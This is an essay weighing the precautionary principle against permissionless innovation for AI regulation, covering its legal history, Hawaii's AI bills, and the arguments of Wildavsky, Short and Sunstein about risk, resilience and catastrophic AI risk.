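# Permissionless innovation and the case against precaution in AI regulation

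## What the precautionary principle requires

The precautionary principle is a rule for handling activities that may cause serious harm when the science on that harm is unsettled. Under the weak form, a lack of full scientific proof is no reason to postpone protection. Under the strong form, an activity must stay restricted until its backers show that it is safe. Governments first adopted the principle in environmental law and later extended it to food, medicines and public health. Some legislators and legal scholars now want to apply it to artificial intelligence.

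Opponents of the precautionary principle favor permissionless innovation, a default under which anyone may try a new technology without prior approval and government deals with problems as they arise. Many accept that AI carries risk but argue that precaution would do more harm than it prevents. The strength of that argument depends partly on which version of the principle they mean, because the strong form requires far more of a government than the weak form, which requires very little.

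### From German air law to Wingspread

*The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015) traces the idea to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle", which emerged in the 1970s as West Germany prepared laws on air pollution. Part of its appeal came from past failures to act in time. Companies put lead in petrol from the 1920s until the 1990s, and researchers have since linked high exposure in children to brain damage. Asbestos is another standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded such dangers for lack of proof, and that by the time scientists had linked asbestos to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

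The principle entered international agreements in the 1980s, and its wording soon began to change. In 1987 ministers meeting on the protection of the North Sea agreed that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before anyone had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they undertook to act against persistent and toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The 1987 wording allows governments to act on incomplete proof, while the 1990 wording, read literally, commits them to act without any proof.

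The best-known weak formulation is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. In the same year, the European Union's member states put the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty without defining it.

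The best-known strong formulation came from a private meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an advocacy group, gathered 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists there. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their complaint that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis favored new products when the evidence was uncertain, and that people injured by those products then had the difficult task of proving the cause. The participants called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if some causal links remain unproven. They also wanted "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" to carry the burden of proof, so the proponent would have to produce the evidence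 and would lose if there were none.

### Where the weak and strong forms part

The two texts are more alike than their reputations suggest, since both allow action before the science is complete. They differ in how bad the threat has to be, who must supply the evidence, and what a government should then do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the principle's strong form, takes it in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and even if the economic cost is high.

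| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | Strong form as Sunstein defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Less than full certainty about serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty about a threat of harm | Speculative evidence of a possible risk |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On the proponent | On whoever creates the risk |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after a look at all alternatives, including "no action" | Regulation, even if the cost is high |

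Writers usually classify the Wingspread statement as the strong form of the principle, which is accurate for its burden of proof. It is vaguer about the remedy. The participants did not call for a ban on everything unproven, though a regulator who took their burden of proof literally could end up close to one. Bourguignon's scale includes a "maximal" reading, on which uncertainty makes legislation necessary until someone proves the absence of hazard. Most official bodies have adopted a much less strict standard. In guidance from 2000, the European Commission said precautionary measures should be proportionate, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to review as the science develops. Bourguignon reports that most experts do not think the principle by itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

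Critics and defenders of the precautionary principle often argue about different things. Bourguignon observes that those who call the principle dangerous mostly have the maximal reading in mind, while those who defend it mostly have the minimal one. Sunstein grants that the weak versions are "unobjectionable and important", since people buy smoke detectors and fasten seatbelts against hazards that are far from certain. His target in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) is the strong form, which he considers incoherent because every option, including inaction, creates some risk.

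Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes critics as holding that the principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on how it is read. The charge of vacuity has some merit against the Rio Declaration. A legislator who accepts Principle 15 knows that uncertainty is no excuse for delay, but still has to decide how much evidence is enough and how much protection is worthwhile.

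### Two mistakes and a default

A regulator who faces an unfamiliar product can go wrong by restricting something harmless or by allowing something harmful. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, or false positives and false negatives. Better evidence reduces both, but regulators usually have to decide before the evidence is complete, and they rely on a default for whatever it hasn't settled.

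An invented example shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose companies propose 100 new products, of which 10 are harmful, and testing correctly settles 60 of the cases. If the same share of the remaining 40 is harmful, 4 of them are harmful and 36 are harmless. A regulator who permits every product not proved dangerous will let through the 4 harmful ones and block nothing by mistake. A regulator who restricts every product not proved safe will stop those 4 but also block the 36 harmless ones. The products and tests are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the burden of proof. A Portland State University course page draws the same distinction in comparing rules for genetically modified crops. The American process, which aims to avoid needless restriction, puts the burden on those who allege harm, while precaution puts it on those who introduce the technology.

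Which default is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how often it happens. Let *p* be the chance that a doubtful product is harmful, *H* the loss from allowing a harmful one and *B* the benefit lost by blocking a harmless one. Restriction has the lower expected loss when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If *p* is one in ten, as in the example, *H* has to be more than nine times *B*. If *p* is one in a thousand, *H* has to be more than 999 times *B*. The model is crude (a blocked product may win approval later, and a harmful one may be taken off the market), but it shows where the two sides disagree. Opponents of precaution tend to think that *p* is small and *B* is large. Supporters worry about an *H* so large that even a small *p* is too much. Some add that nobody knows *p*, which raises the separate question of whether the decision should then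 be based on the worst case.

The burden of proof also determines who pays for research. A company that must show its product is safe pays for the tests. If the public must show that the product is dangerous, universities and agencies have to fund the research, and they may not start until people are already ill.

Regulators usually put the burden of proof on innovators by requiring prior approval. A company may not develop or release a product, such as a medicine, until a regulator consents. The European Commission's guidance, reproduced in EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*, describes such regimes as treating products as dangerous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission was referring to products that governments consider dangerous from the outset, and it added that placing the burden on producers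 could not become a general rule.

Liability after harm, by contrast, lets the company release the product without asking permission. If the product injures someone, that person can sue for damages, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand. This depends on the injured person being able to trace the injury to the product, which the Wingspread participants thought was too hard. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove that the company was at fault but must still show that the product caused the harm.

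Precaution also has an opportunity cost, the benefit lost by not taking an option. If an approval rule delays a useful drug by two years, some patients die who would have lived. These deaths are harder to notice than those caused by a bad drug, because nobody can say which patients the drug would have saved. The phrase "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration lets regulators consider this loss, but the strong form of the principle, as Sunstein defines it, does not.

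### What makes catastrophic AI risk different

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Such a catastrophe could result from people deliberately using AI for destruction or from AI systems acting against human intentions.

Most regulation deals with harms that people can respond to afterward. A car with faulty brakes injures a limited number of people. The survivors can sue, the manufacturer can recall the car, and engineers can fix the next model. These remedies depend on courts, companies and regulators that still work after the accident. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a permanent loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to order a recall. A smaller catastrophe that killed millions would leave courts working, but the damages could easily exceed what any company could pay.

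Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, build a legal argument on this difference. They note that existing AI rules mostly address discrete risks such as consumer safety, cybersecurity and privacy. They concede that there is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it highly probable. But they argue that the harm would be so large and so final that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction, and that states therefore have a duty under international law to regulate. That duty is open to challenge because, as Bourguignon notes, it is still disputed whether precaution is a general principle of international law or a non-binding guideline. The claim that irreversible harm calls for some kind of action is easier to defend. It needs only the weak form of the principle, and human extinction clearly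 fits Rio's trigger of "serious or irreversible damage". It is harder to decide how far a government should go, and on what evidence, and Rio offers little guidance on this beyond the word "cost-effective".

### The Hawaii bill

In January 2024 the Hawaii state senator Mike Gabbard introduced a bill based on a strict version of the precautionary principle. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as SB 2572, would have created a state office to regulate AI "in accordance with the precautionary principle". Under the bill's definition, government must take preventive action in the face of uncertainty, and the burden of proof shifts to those who want to undertake an innovation. The state must also regulate any activity that poses a substantial possible risk to people's health or safety or to the environment, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative".

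This is the strong form on every count. The evidence may be speculative, the innovator carries the burden, and nobody could deploy an AI product in the state without first submitting "affirmative proof" of its safety. The third part of the definition also matches, almost word for word, Sunstein's formula for the principle at its least defensible, which he had set out in order to attack it. The drafters added "substantial" and left out his clause about high economic costs. It is unclear whether they knew the source of the wording they had adopted as the law's purpose.

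They justified the bill partly by existential risk, citing open letters from 2023 that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They listed "nonexistential" risks separately, such as bias, misinformation and cyber-attacks. The requirement of proof still applied to all AI products, including low-risk ones, though the office was to focus on high-risk uses and demand more proof for them. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected that the bill could cover spam filters and product recommendations.

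State officials also had reservations about the bill. Murdock (2024), Hawaii's chief information officer, opposed it in *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock*. He warned that there were too few qualified experts to staff the new office and that companies might have to update their filings daily or weekly. He preferred a review of companies' internal controls, combined with strict liability for anyone distributing AI products that cause harm. The department that was supposed to house the office said it lacked the expertise and suggested Murdock's office instead.

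In testimony filed alongside Murdock's, the Department of the Attorney General proposed an amendment defining "safe", which the drafters had left undefined. The definition weighed the level of risk and harm against "the potential benefits", and the amendment explicitly required written approval. This would have kept prior approval while letting the regulator count opportunity cost. The amendment also bears on a common criticism of the bill. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, treats the precautionary principle as a demand for proof that a product will never harm anyone. The bill set no standard for safety, so a cautious official could have read it as requiring such proof.

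Two Senate committees heard the bill on February 15, 2024 and deferred it the same day, according to LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024). The Hawaii House Committee on Higher Education & Technology amended the House version, saying the new office might be "premature". It replaced the office with a working group and moved the effective date to July 1, 3000 "to encourage further discussion" (*Stand. Com. Rep. No. 29-24*, 2024). That version died after referral to the House Finance Committee. The original proposal returned in January 2026 with the same definition of the precautionary principle. According to Civil Beat's *SB 2923* (2026), it was referred to committees a week later, received no further action, and failed.

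Hawaii did pass a much narrower AI law that year. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed by the governor on July 14 as Act 248, covers AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate a continuing human relationship. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a person when a reasonable user might think otherwise, adopt protocols for conversations about suicide, and avoid certain tactics that keep minors engaged. Operators do not need approval before release. Legislators based the act on reports and research about harm to minors, and cited a New Mexico jury's verdict against Meta over the safety of its platforms. Fukumoto (2026) notes in *We Can and Should Do Better Next Session on AI* that child safety drew the most agreement among legislators, while all of Hawaii's bills for a broader AI governance framework stalled in committee. Act 248 does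 not mention the existential risks that appeared in the earlier bills.

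## Wildavsky's argument that safety is learned by trial and error

Decades before the Hawaii bill, Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that nobody can prove in advance that anything really new is safe, and that a government that demands such proof makes people less safe. He set out this view most fully in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to regulation because he thought it led to deaths, whereas other critics often complain that it wastes money. He reasoned that a society finds out what is safe by trying things and learning from its errors.

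### A letter after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gases. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days later, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had refuted his earlier article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", since he had never claimed that accidents would not happen. He objected to a rule he called trial without error, which permits nothing new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He wrote that under this rule "you can't do anything new at all", and that it would have blocked the steam engine.

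Wildavsky argued that the first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and that engineers make the second generation safer by fixing what went wrong with the first, which they can't do if nobody built it. He also pointed out that proving a negative is expensive. A company that must show that no harm will occur has to rule out one hypothetical accident after another, and a determined critic can always think of one more. And he insisted on comparing nuclear power with the other energy sources people could get in the next decade at a price they would pay. More expensive energy hurts the poor most, in their health as well as their income.

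Wildavsky also objected to erring on the side of caution. A risk assessment already weighs the chance of each outcome by how bad it would be, so an assessor who then adds "Let's be conservative" is, in his view, just protecting a policy preference. In Michael Phillips's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, he said that engineers used to estimate the maximum load on a bridge and multiply it by ten or a hundred, whereas assessors now add a margin at every step of a process that may have two hundred steps. These margins compound, so an assessor who doubles the estimate at only ten steps ends up with a figure 1,024 times the original and little idea of the real risk. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it hardly shows that safety margins are a mistake, since the bridge engineers also used a large one.

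### From three principles to resilience

Wildavsky divided strategies for safety into two kinds. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to learn from them. *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his 1988 book, gives a medical example of each. Banning the sale of certain drugs is anticipation, while a drug industry that can create new medicines for new diseases is a form of resilience.

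His preference for resilience rests on three principles, which the sociologist James Short (1990) sets out in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long and mostly critical review. The principle of uncertainty is that nobody can ever be sure how things will turn out. Wildavsky told Phillips that he could find nobody who had predicted any important development in his lifetime, such as the computer revolution, nuclear warfare or feminism. Nuclear warfare is a poor example, since H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Wildavsky was concerned about the waste that bad forecasts cause, because many of the evils that a society spends money guarding against never arrive or turn out to be mild.

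The axiom of connectedness holds that safety and harm "are intertwined in the same acts and objects". Chlorine in tap water forms small amounts of chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but untreated water makes people sick in other ways. Walter Olson gives more examples in Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of the book. If regulators ban the sweetener cyclamate, people consume more saccharin, and if regulators block nuclear power, utilities burn more coal. A rule that removes one hazard may therefore create another or preserve an older one.

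The rule of sacrifice, the least familiar of the principles, holds that the stability of a whole system depends on risk-taking by its parts. In a competitive market some firms fail, their rivals learn from the failures, and the economy as a whole adapts. Short reports that Wildavsky used the rule to argue against state rescues of large firms. Wildavsky also drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations in stable climates were less able to absorb extreme weather than populations used to constant disturbance (quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*). Despite the rule's name, Wildavsky denied that individuals must give up "their lives or limbs" for the collective, as quoted in AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), an essay that applies the book to artificial intelligence.

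Wildavsky added a claim about wealth. Resilience takes resources that people can turn to many uses, because nobody knows in advance what the next emergency will require. In an article for Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky list organizational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. He thought that decentralized trial and error builds up such resources faster than any other system. With that addition, the argument runs as follows:

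1. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which new things will prove dangerous.
2. Most things that do harm also do some good, so forbidding them gives up benefits to safety and leaves older hazards in place.
3. People learn which things are safe largely by using them, and small failures teach this without endangering the whole society.
4. Successful trials make a society richer and more knowledgeable, which helps it cope with dangers that nobody foresaw.
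5. Trial without error stops the trials, and with them both the lessons and the wealth.
6. Resilience should therefore be the usual strategy, and anticipation the exception.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Short quotes with approval Wildavsky's line that "one must sample the unknown in small doses". If the doses are small, the people who were not hurt can learn from what happened to those who were. The argument is much weaker if the first harmful dose is very large.

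### Are richer societies safer?

Overall, wealth and safety are strongly correlated. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1981) cites British figures in which the death rate rises as income falls, at every age. Econlib's tables show that annual deaths in America fell from 1,622 per 100,000 people in 1900–04 to 840 in 2003. Over the same period, deaths from tuberculosis fell from 185 per 100,000 to 0.3. Infant deaths fell from 140 per 1,000 births in 1900 to 7 in 2002.

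In *Wealthier Is Healthier*, an essay adapted from remarks he made in October 1979, Wildavsky explained how economic growth might improve health without anyone intending it. When Cyrus McCormick invented the mechanical reaper, he was probably thinking about farm output and profits, but the reaper made food cheaper, which improved nutrition. Money also buys what Wildavsky called layers of redundancy, such as a babysitter or a plumber, that protect a household when something goes wrong.

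Judging a particular regulation from this correlation is much harder, because it requires knowing how much health a society loses when a rule makes it slightly poorer. Both Reason and Econlib quote an estimate by the lawyer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. According to Reason's *Regulation*, the White House budget office once used this kind of reasoning against a workplace rule on air contaminants, telling the Occupational Safety and Health Administration that the cost could kill more people than the rule saved. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, proposes as a minimum test that a regulation must save more people than it kills.

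That is a sensible test in principle, but the evidence for applying it is thin. Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who mostly agreed with Wildavsky, pointed out in a Cato Institute review of *Searching for Safety* that the wealth claim holds on average but not always at the margin. Utah was relatively poor but had much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada, apparently because of how people lived. Wildavsky was not entirely consistent about exceptions. *Richer is Safer* (1980), an earlier version of the 1981 article, allows for one "at the highest levels" of wealth, while the Econlib article calls the link between national wealth and health a rule without exception. He also conceded in *Wealthier Is Healthier* that nobody could prove his case that growth does more for health than medical spending, because nobody can recover the opportunities a society passed up. That should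 make his followers as cautious about claiming lives lost to regulation as they want regulators to be about claiming lives saved.

### When anticipation is the better strategy

As Short summarizes it, Wildavsky thought anticipation was the better strategy only when people can reliably predict the change that threatens them and know well what to do about it. If either condition is not met, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a preventive measure may do more harm than good and give up health benefits. The examples below do not come from the book.

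| | People know what to do | People do not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Change is predictable** | Anticipation: a known toxin, such as lead in petrol | More resilience, less anticipation: an inherited disease with a familiar course and no treatment |
| **Change is hard to predict** | More resilience, less anticipation: a new strain of influenza, which vaccine makers know how to fight once they see it | Resilience: a new technology in its first years of use |

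Lead belongs with anticipation today because its harm is well known and refiners can make petrol without it. A new technology belongs in the opposite cell, since nobody has used it long enough to know how it fails or how to fix it. Products move between the cells as evidence comes in, and the evidence often consists of injuries, as it did with asbestos. Wildavsky would reply that people learn which hazards to prevent only through experience, which is true, but some people are still harmed in the process.

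Wildavsky's conditions for prevention are also stricter than they need to be. *Anticipation Versus Resilience* lists them as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated", and he told Phillips that the remedy must not be worse than the disease. Taken literally, the requirement to know when would rule out smoke detectors, because homeowners can't predict the date of a fire. They install alarms because some houses burn every year and an alarm is cheap. For a frequent hazard, knowing roughly how often it occurs seems to be enough to justify prevention.

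### What Wildavsky conceded

According to the publisher's description of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In the 1979 letter, he described the choice as one of balance and said that leaving everything to resilience would "overload capability for response". For example, a fire service that can handle ten fires a night will not cope with a thousand, however well it learns from each. He proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they occurred.

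He applied the same reasoning to nuclear power, which he was defending. If it looked likely to dominate the energy supply, he wrote, "I would want to limit it", though he saw little danger of that at the time. He worried about dependence on any single source. A country that uses several kinds of energy can switch if one fails, and he thought solar power desirable for that reason. He also made a related argument against precaution. He argued that expensive safety rules drive out small firms and leave the risk to a few large organizations that all manage it in the same way. That may make an accident less likely, but he expected any accident that did happen to be far worse.

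Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had made the most important concession a year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They described a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, they wrote, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". But they also saw that, while the evils that actually appear are limited in number, the nightmares that might occur are "potentially limitless". A society may exhaust itself preparing for all of them, but if it ignores them it may miss the one that destroys it.

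Wildavsky interpreted this exception narrowly. He discussed genetically engineered organisms with Phillips, noting that even the harshest critics thought an accident unlikely but feared that it could be very bad. He replied that nobody had caught so much as a cold from the work, and that the benefits to medicine and farming were large and near. So a severe possible outcome was not enough for him if the chance was remote and the benefits substantial. His reply relied on agreement that the chance was remote, so it's unclear what he would have said about a severe danger whose likelihood the experts disputed.

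Later work in ecology, a field Wildavsky drew on heavily, gives prevention a larger role than he did. *The Shape of Ecosystem Management to Come* says preventing damage is often far more efficient than coping with it, and that managers would be irresponsible not to try to anticipate the risks they understand. It also recommends resilience, for the losses that prevention misses and for dangers nobody has thought of.

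### Short's objections

Short accepted much of Wildavsky's theory, including the first two principles and the value of early risks for long-term safety. But he thought Wildavsky went too far in concluding that resilience is nearly always superior, and that some of Wildavsky's assumptions were "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous".

One of Short's objections concerns fairness, because Wildavsky counted benefits and harms for society as a whole and paid little attention to who received which. Short wrote that vague future benefits are unlikely to comfort people whose lives may suffer from other people's errors. Wildavsky partly answered this in a letter on voluntary and involuntary dangers. He argued that calling a danger involuntary already means calling it unacceptable, so its being involuntary can't be a reason for rejecting it. This is partly right, since people do reclassify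 risks when their politics change. But it doesn't answer the objection in an ordinary case, such as a family living downwind of a chemical plant, who had no say in the trial and get little of the profit. Wildavsky's assurance that nobody has to give up life or limb doesn't help them either, because he told Phillips that trial and error undoubtedly causes harm, and someone has to suffer it.

The fairness objection does not refute the main thesis, since an unfair process could still make a society safer on average. It does suggest that trial and error needs some way of compensating the people it harms. In a review for the Cato Institute, Katzman was surprised that Wildavsky was so critical of American injury law, which spreads the losses from accidents and may make new technology more acceptable. Precaution also has unfair effects, such as the harm Wildavsky says expensive energy does to the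 poor.

Short's objection about tightly coupled systems is stronger. Wildavsky argued that competition and backup parts make a system safe by dividing its risks, provided that the failure of a part is independent of the failure of its backups. Short thought this condition critical. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail on one day in 100, and the failures are independent, both will be out on one day in 10,000. But if the pumps share a design flaw or a power supply, a single fault can stop both, and the backup adds very little safety. Short cited the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. One of Perrow's leading examples was Three Mile Island. The public did survive that accident and learn from it, as Wildavsky's theory would predict, but the radiation dose was small partly because engineers had anticipated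 a possible accident and put a containment building around the reactor before anyone knew whether it would be needed.

Short also disputed where the gains in health had come from. Wildavsky inferred that because society keeps getting safer while people introduce new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that scientists had discovered many of these "new" hazards rather than introduced them, and that health had improved partly because of public monitoring that might not have happened without active governments. The decline of typhoid supports his point. The disease killed 27 Americans per 100,000 in 1900–04 and almost none by 1950, according to Econlib, and clean public water was a large part of the reason. Private invention and economic growth helped pay for the waterworks, but the decline was not the result of unregulated trial and error alone.

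Wildavsky's argument can accommodate some of this. He told Phillips that public-health measures were a proper use of prevention. Monitoring also fits his definition of resilience, since it detects harm after it appears and lets people respond. The history therefore supports public spending on detecting harm more clearly than it supports requiring approval before any product goes on sale. But it still undermines his inference, because he credits the new products with gains that may have come from the people monitoring them.

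Two of Short's other doubts concern the same premise about small failures. He thought firms often put short-term interests ahead of the learning Wildavsky described, and that governments and unions were no better. People outside a company can't learn from an error it conceals. He also warned that damage to the biosphere might be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, in which case a long run of tolerable results would be a poor guide to the next one.

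### Which cell frontier AI belongs in

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, published its essay in November 2024, two months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. AEI drew three lessons from Wildavsky. The first is that uncertainty about AI will never go away. The second is that people have to search for safety and cannot simply choose it, so safety work cannot be separated from progress in AI. The third is that a system adapts only if its parts face risks, so open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify) should be "a cornerstone of any AI safety strategy".

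Supporters of precaution would agree that uncertainty will persist, so that lesson does little to settle the argument. The case for open-source AI is that open release lets many people probe a model, find its faults and build defenses, much as competing firms learn from one another. But the rule of sacrifice works only if the parts fail separately, and if thousands of companies run copies of one model, they all share its flaws. Wildavsky's 1979 writing on energy seems to favor several independently built models, and perhaps a limit on any one that came to dominate, whether or not people could download it.

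AEI quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility "just like every other future" one might imagine. Wildavsky, by contrast, wanted to rank distant dangers and guard against the most likely and the worst.

The essay does not mention the two-by-two choice or these concessions. The choice is not straightforward to apply to a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, because such a model can do several kinds of harm. Some are familiar, such as harm to suicidal teenagers. Chatbot companies know these teenagers will write to their products and can prepare for it, as Hawaii's Act 248 requires. Such harms belong in or near the anticipation cell, and nothing in Wildavsky's theory counts against a narrow law on them.

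Catastrophic AI risk falls in a different cell of the two-by-two, where predictability and know-how are both low and the better choice is resilience. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)* notes that the idea of losing control to intelligent machines is as old as computer science, so such a catastrophe would not be a surprise in the way that AIDS was. But it is still hard to predict. Experts disagree about how likely it is, and nobody can say when it would come or which system would cause it. Experts also don't know how to prevent it reliably. The same paper describes alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as technically uncertain.

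Wildavsky's argument for resilience helps opponents of regulation less than it may appear to, because people have to build resilience. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies (2026)* finds that existing efforts focus heavily on prevention, through testing, usage limits and audits, with few proposals for coordination and crisis management. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls resilience overlooked and highly tractable, since it requires neither slower AI development nor a solution to alignment. Anyone who takes Wildavsky seriously should want much more work on resilience, and his emphasis on general wealth and knowledge does not remove the need for specific plans.

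Simulation might offer some lessons with less harm than real trials. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm (2025)* recommends simulating the effects of AI rules before governments adopt them, mainly to reveal unintended consequences. Wildavsky would probably have welcomed the discovery of errors but doubted that simulation could replace experience. In his 1979 letter, he quoted the economist Herbert Simon's view that the world "will always remain the largest laboratory".

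A bigger problem is that the two-by-two choice ignores how bad the harm could be. A new sweetener and an AI system that might escape human control can end up in the same cell. Wildavsky and Weiner also consider whether the affected system could recover. If it could not, their 1978 essay supports anticipation even where forecasts are poor, and this plausibly covers catastrophic AI risk. Their warning about limitless nightmares still applies, because a regulator who acted on every catastrophe that someone could describe would be back to trial without error. People who want to anticipate an AI catastrophe therefore need to explain why it deserves scarce resources when so many other imaginable dangers do not, and they need evidence about how it could happen.

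## Sunstein's argument that strict precaution forbids every option

Wildavsky thought that precaution usually makes people less safe. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, had a more basic objection to the strong form of the principle. He argued that, applied consistently, it would forbid a government both to act and to leave things alone. Sunstein (2002) gave a short version of the argument in *The Paralyzing Principle* and developed it at length the following year in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*.

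### The argument and two of its cases

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The strong form requires government to restrict any step that carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Regulating is a step, and so is doing nothing.
3. In the cases that regulators actually argue about, every available step carries a possible risk of this kind.
4. The strong form therefore forbids every available step.
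5. A rule that forbids every option gives no help in choosing between them.

Sunstein (2008) writes in *Precautions & nature* that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". This differs from the common complaint that guarding against every remote danger would bankrupt a country. Sunstein thinks that complaint is partly right but overlooks that poverty is dangerous too, so a consistent follower of the principle would have to take precautions against the cost of precaution.

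The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Sunstein supports it with three harms of regulation that Wildavsky had also described: lost benefits, more dangerous substitutes and the effect of lower incomes on health. Wildavsky used them to argue for resilience, while Sunstein uses them to show that the strong form contradicts itself.

One of his examples is arsenic in drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, and the decision fell to the Bush administration in 2001. Keeping the old limit risked lives, since estimates of how many the new one would save ranged from about 5 to 112 a year. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that in parts of the West and Midwest, the cost of removing arsenic had already forced water companies to close, and that people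 had then dug wells containing even more arsenic.

The spending may also cause deaths. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs the economy. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. He does not endorse any of these figures, and the evidence behind them is disputed. He doesn't need to, because the strong form counts speculative risks. The example is weaker against a regulator who demands better evidence. That regulator might count the deaths from arsenic but not those from spending, and would then have a reason to choose the lower limit.

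Genetically modified food suits the argument better, since the risks are speculative on both sides. Some people fear that modified crops will seriously damage ecosystems or harm the people who eat them. Others believe that blocking the crops could lead to many deaths, because modification could produce cheaper and more nutritious food, such as the "golden rice" developed for poor countries. Sunstein claims only that a ban and a free market both violate the strong form of the precautionary principle, not that the benefits are certain or that they outweigh the dangers.

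### Why the principle still seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that many people think the strong form tells them what to do, even though it forbids everything, because they apply it to some risks and overlook the rest. No country is cautious about everything. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease. Self-interest explains some of this selectivity, as when European farmers appeal to precaution to keep out American competitors. Sunstein attributes the rest to five habits of mind.

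Loss aversion means people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. In experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it far more than people who had not. Similarly, an injury from a new drug feels like a loss, while a cure that never reaches the market feels like a missed gain. Loss-averse people therefore pay more attention to what a technology may do to them than to what they give up by restricting it.

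A belief that nature is benevolent has a similar effect, because people who hold it take the natural state of things as the baseline and see human intervention as damage. In one survey, 85 percent of toxicologists rejected the statement that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. Sunstein also cites an estimate that man-made sources accounted for only 25 of the 1,265 cancer deaths that radiation caused in England each year.

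People using the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then decline as memories fade. Most people know that arsenic is a poison, but it takes several steps of reasoning to see that strict rules on nuclear power might lead to more deaths from coal.

Under probability neglect, people react to how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider its likelihood. In one experiment, participants would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, they would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. In an experiment by Sunstein, a vivid description of cancer deaths from arsenic similarly made people less sensitive to the odds.

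The broadest of the five is system neglect, the tendency to fix one problem without noticing what the fix does elsewhere. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region, and many, including highly educated ones, caused disasters, such as overgrazing after they increased the number of cattle. The successful players either took small, reversible steps or looked at all the effects at once. In New York City in 1993, parents similarly demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, but changed their minds when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks.

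Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, finds a gap in this account in Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005). If people are biased enough to overlook half the risks, the principle will not paralyze them, and they will reach decisions. Officials who use cost-benefit analysis are biased too, so Sunstein has to show that they reach better decisions. Clarke says the book never shows this, although he thinks a slower argument, based on evidence about how far people can correct their biases, has a good chance of success.

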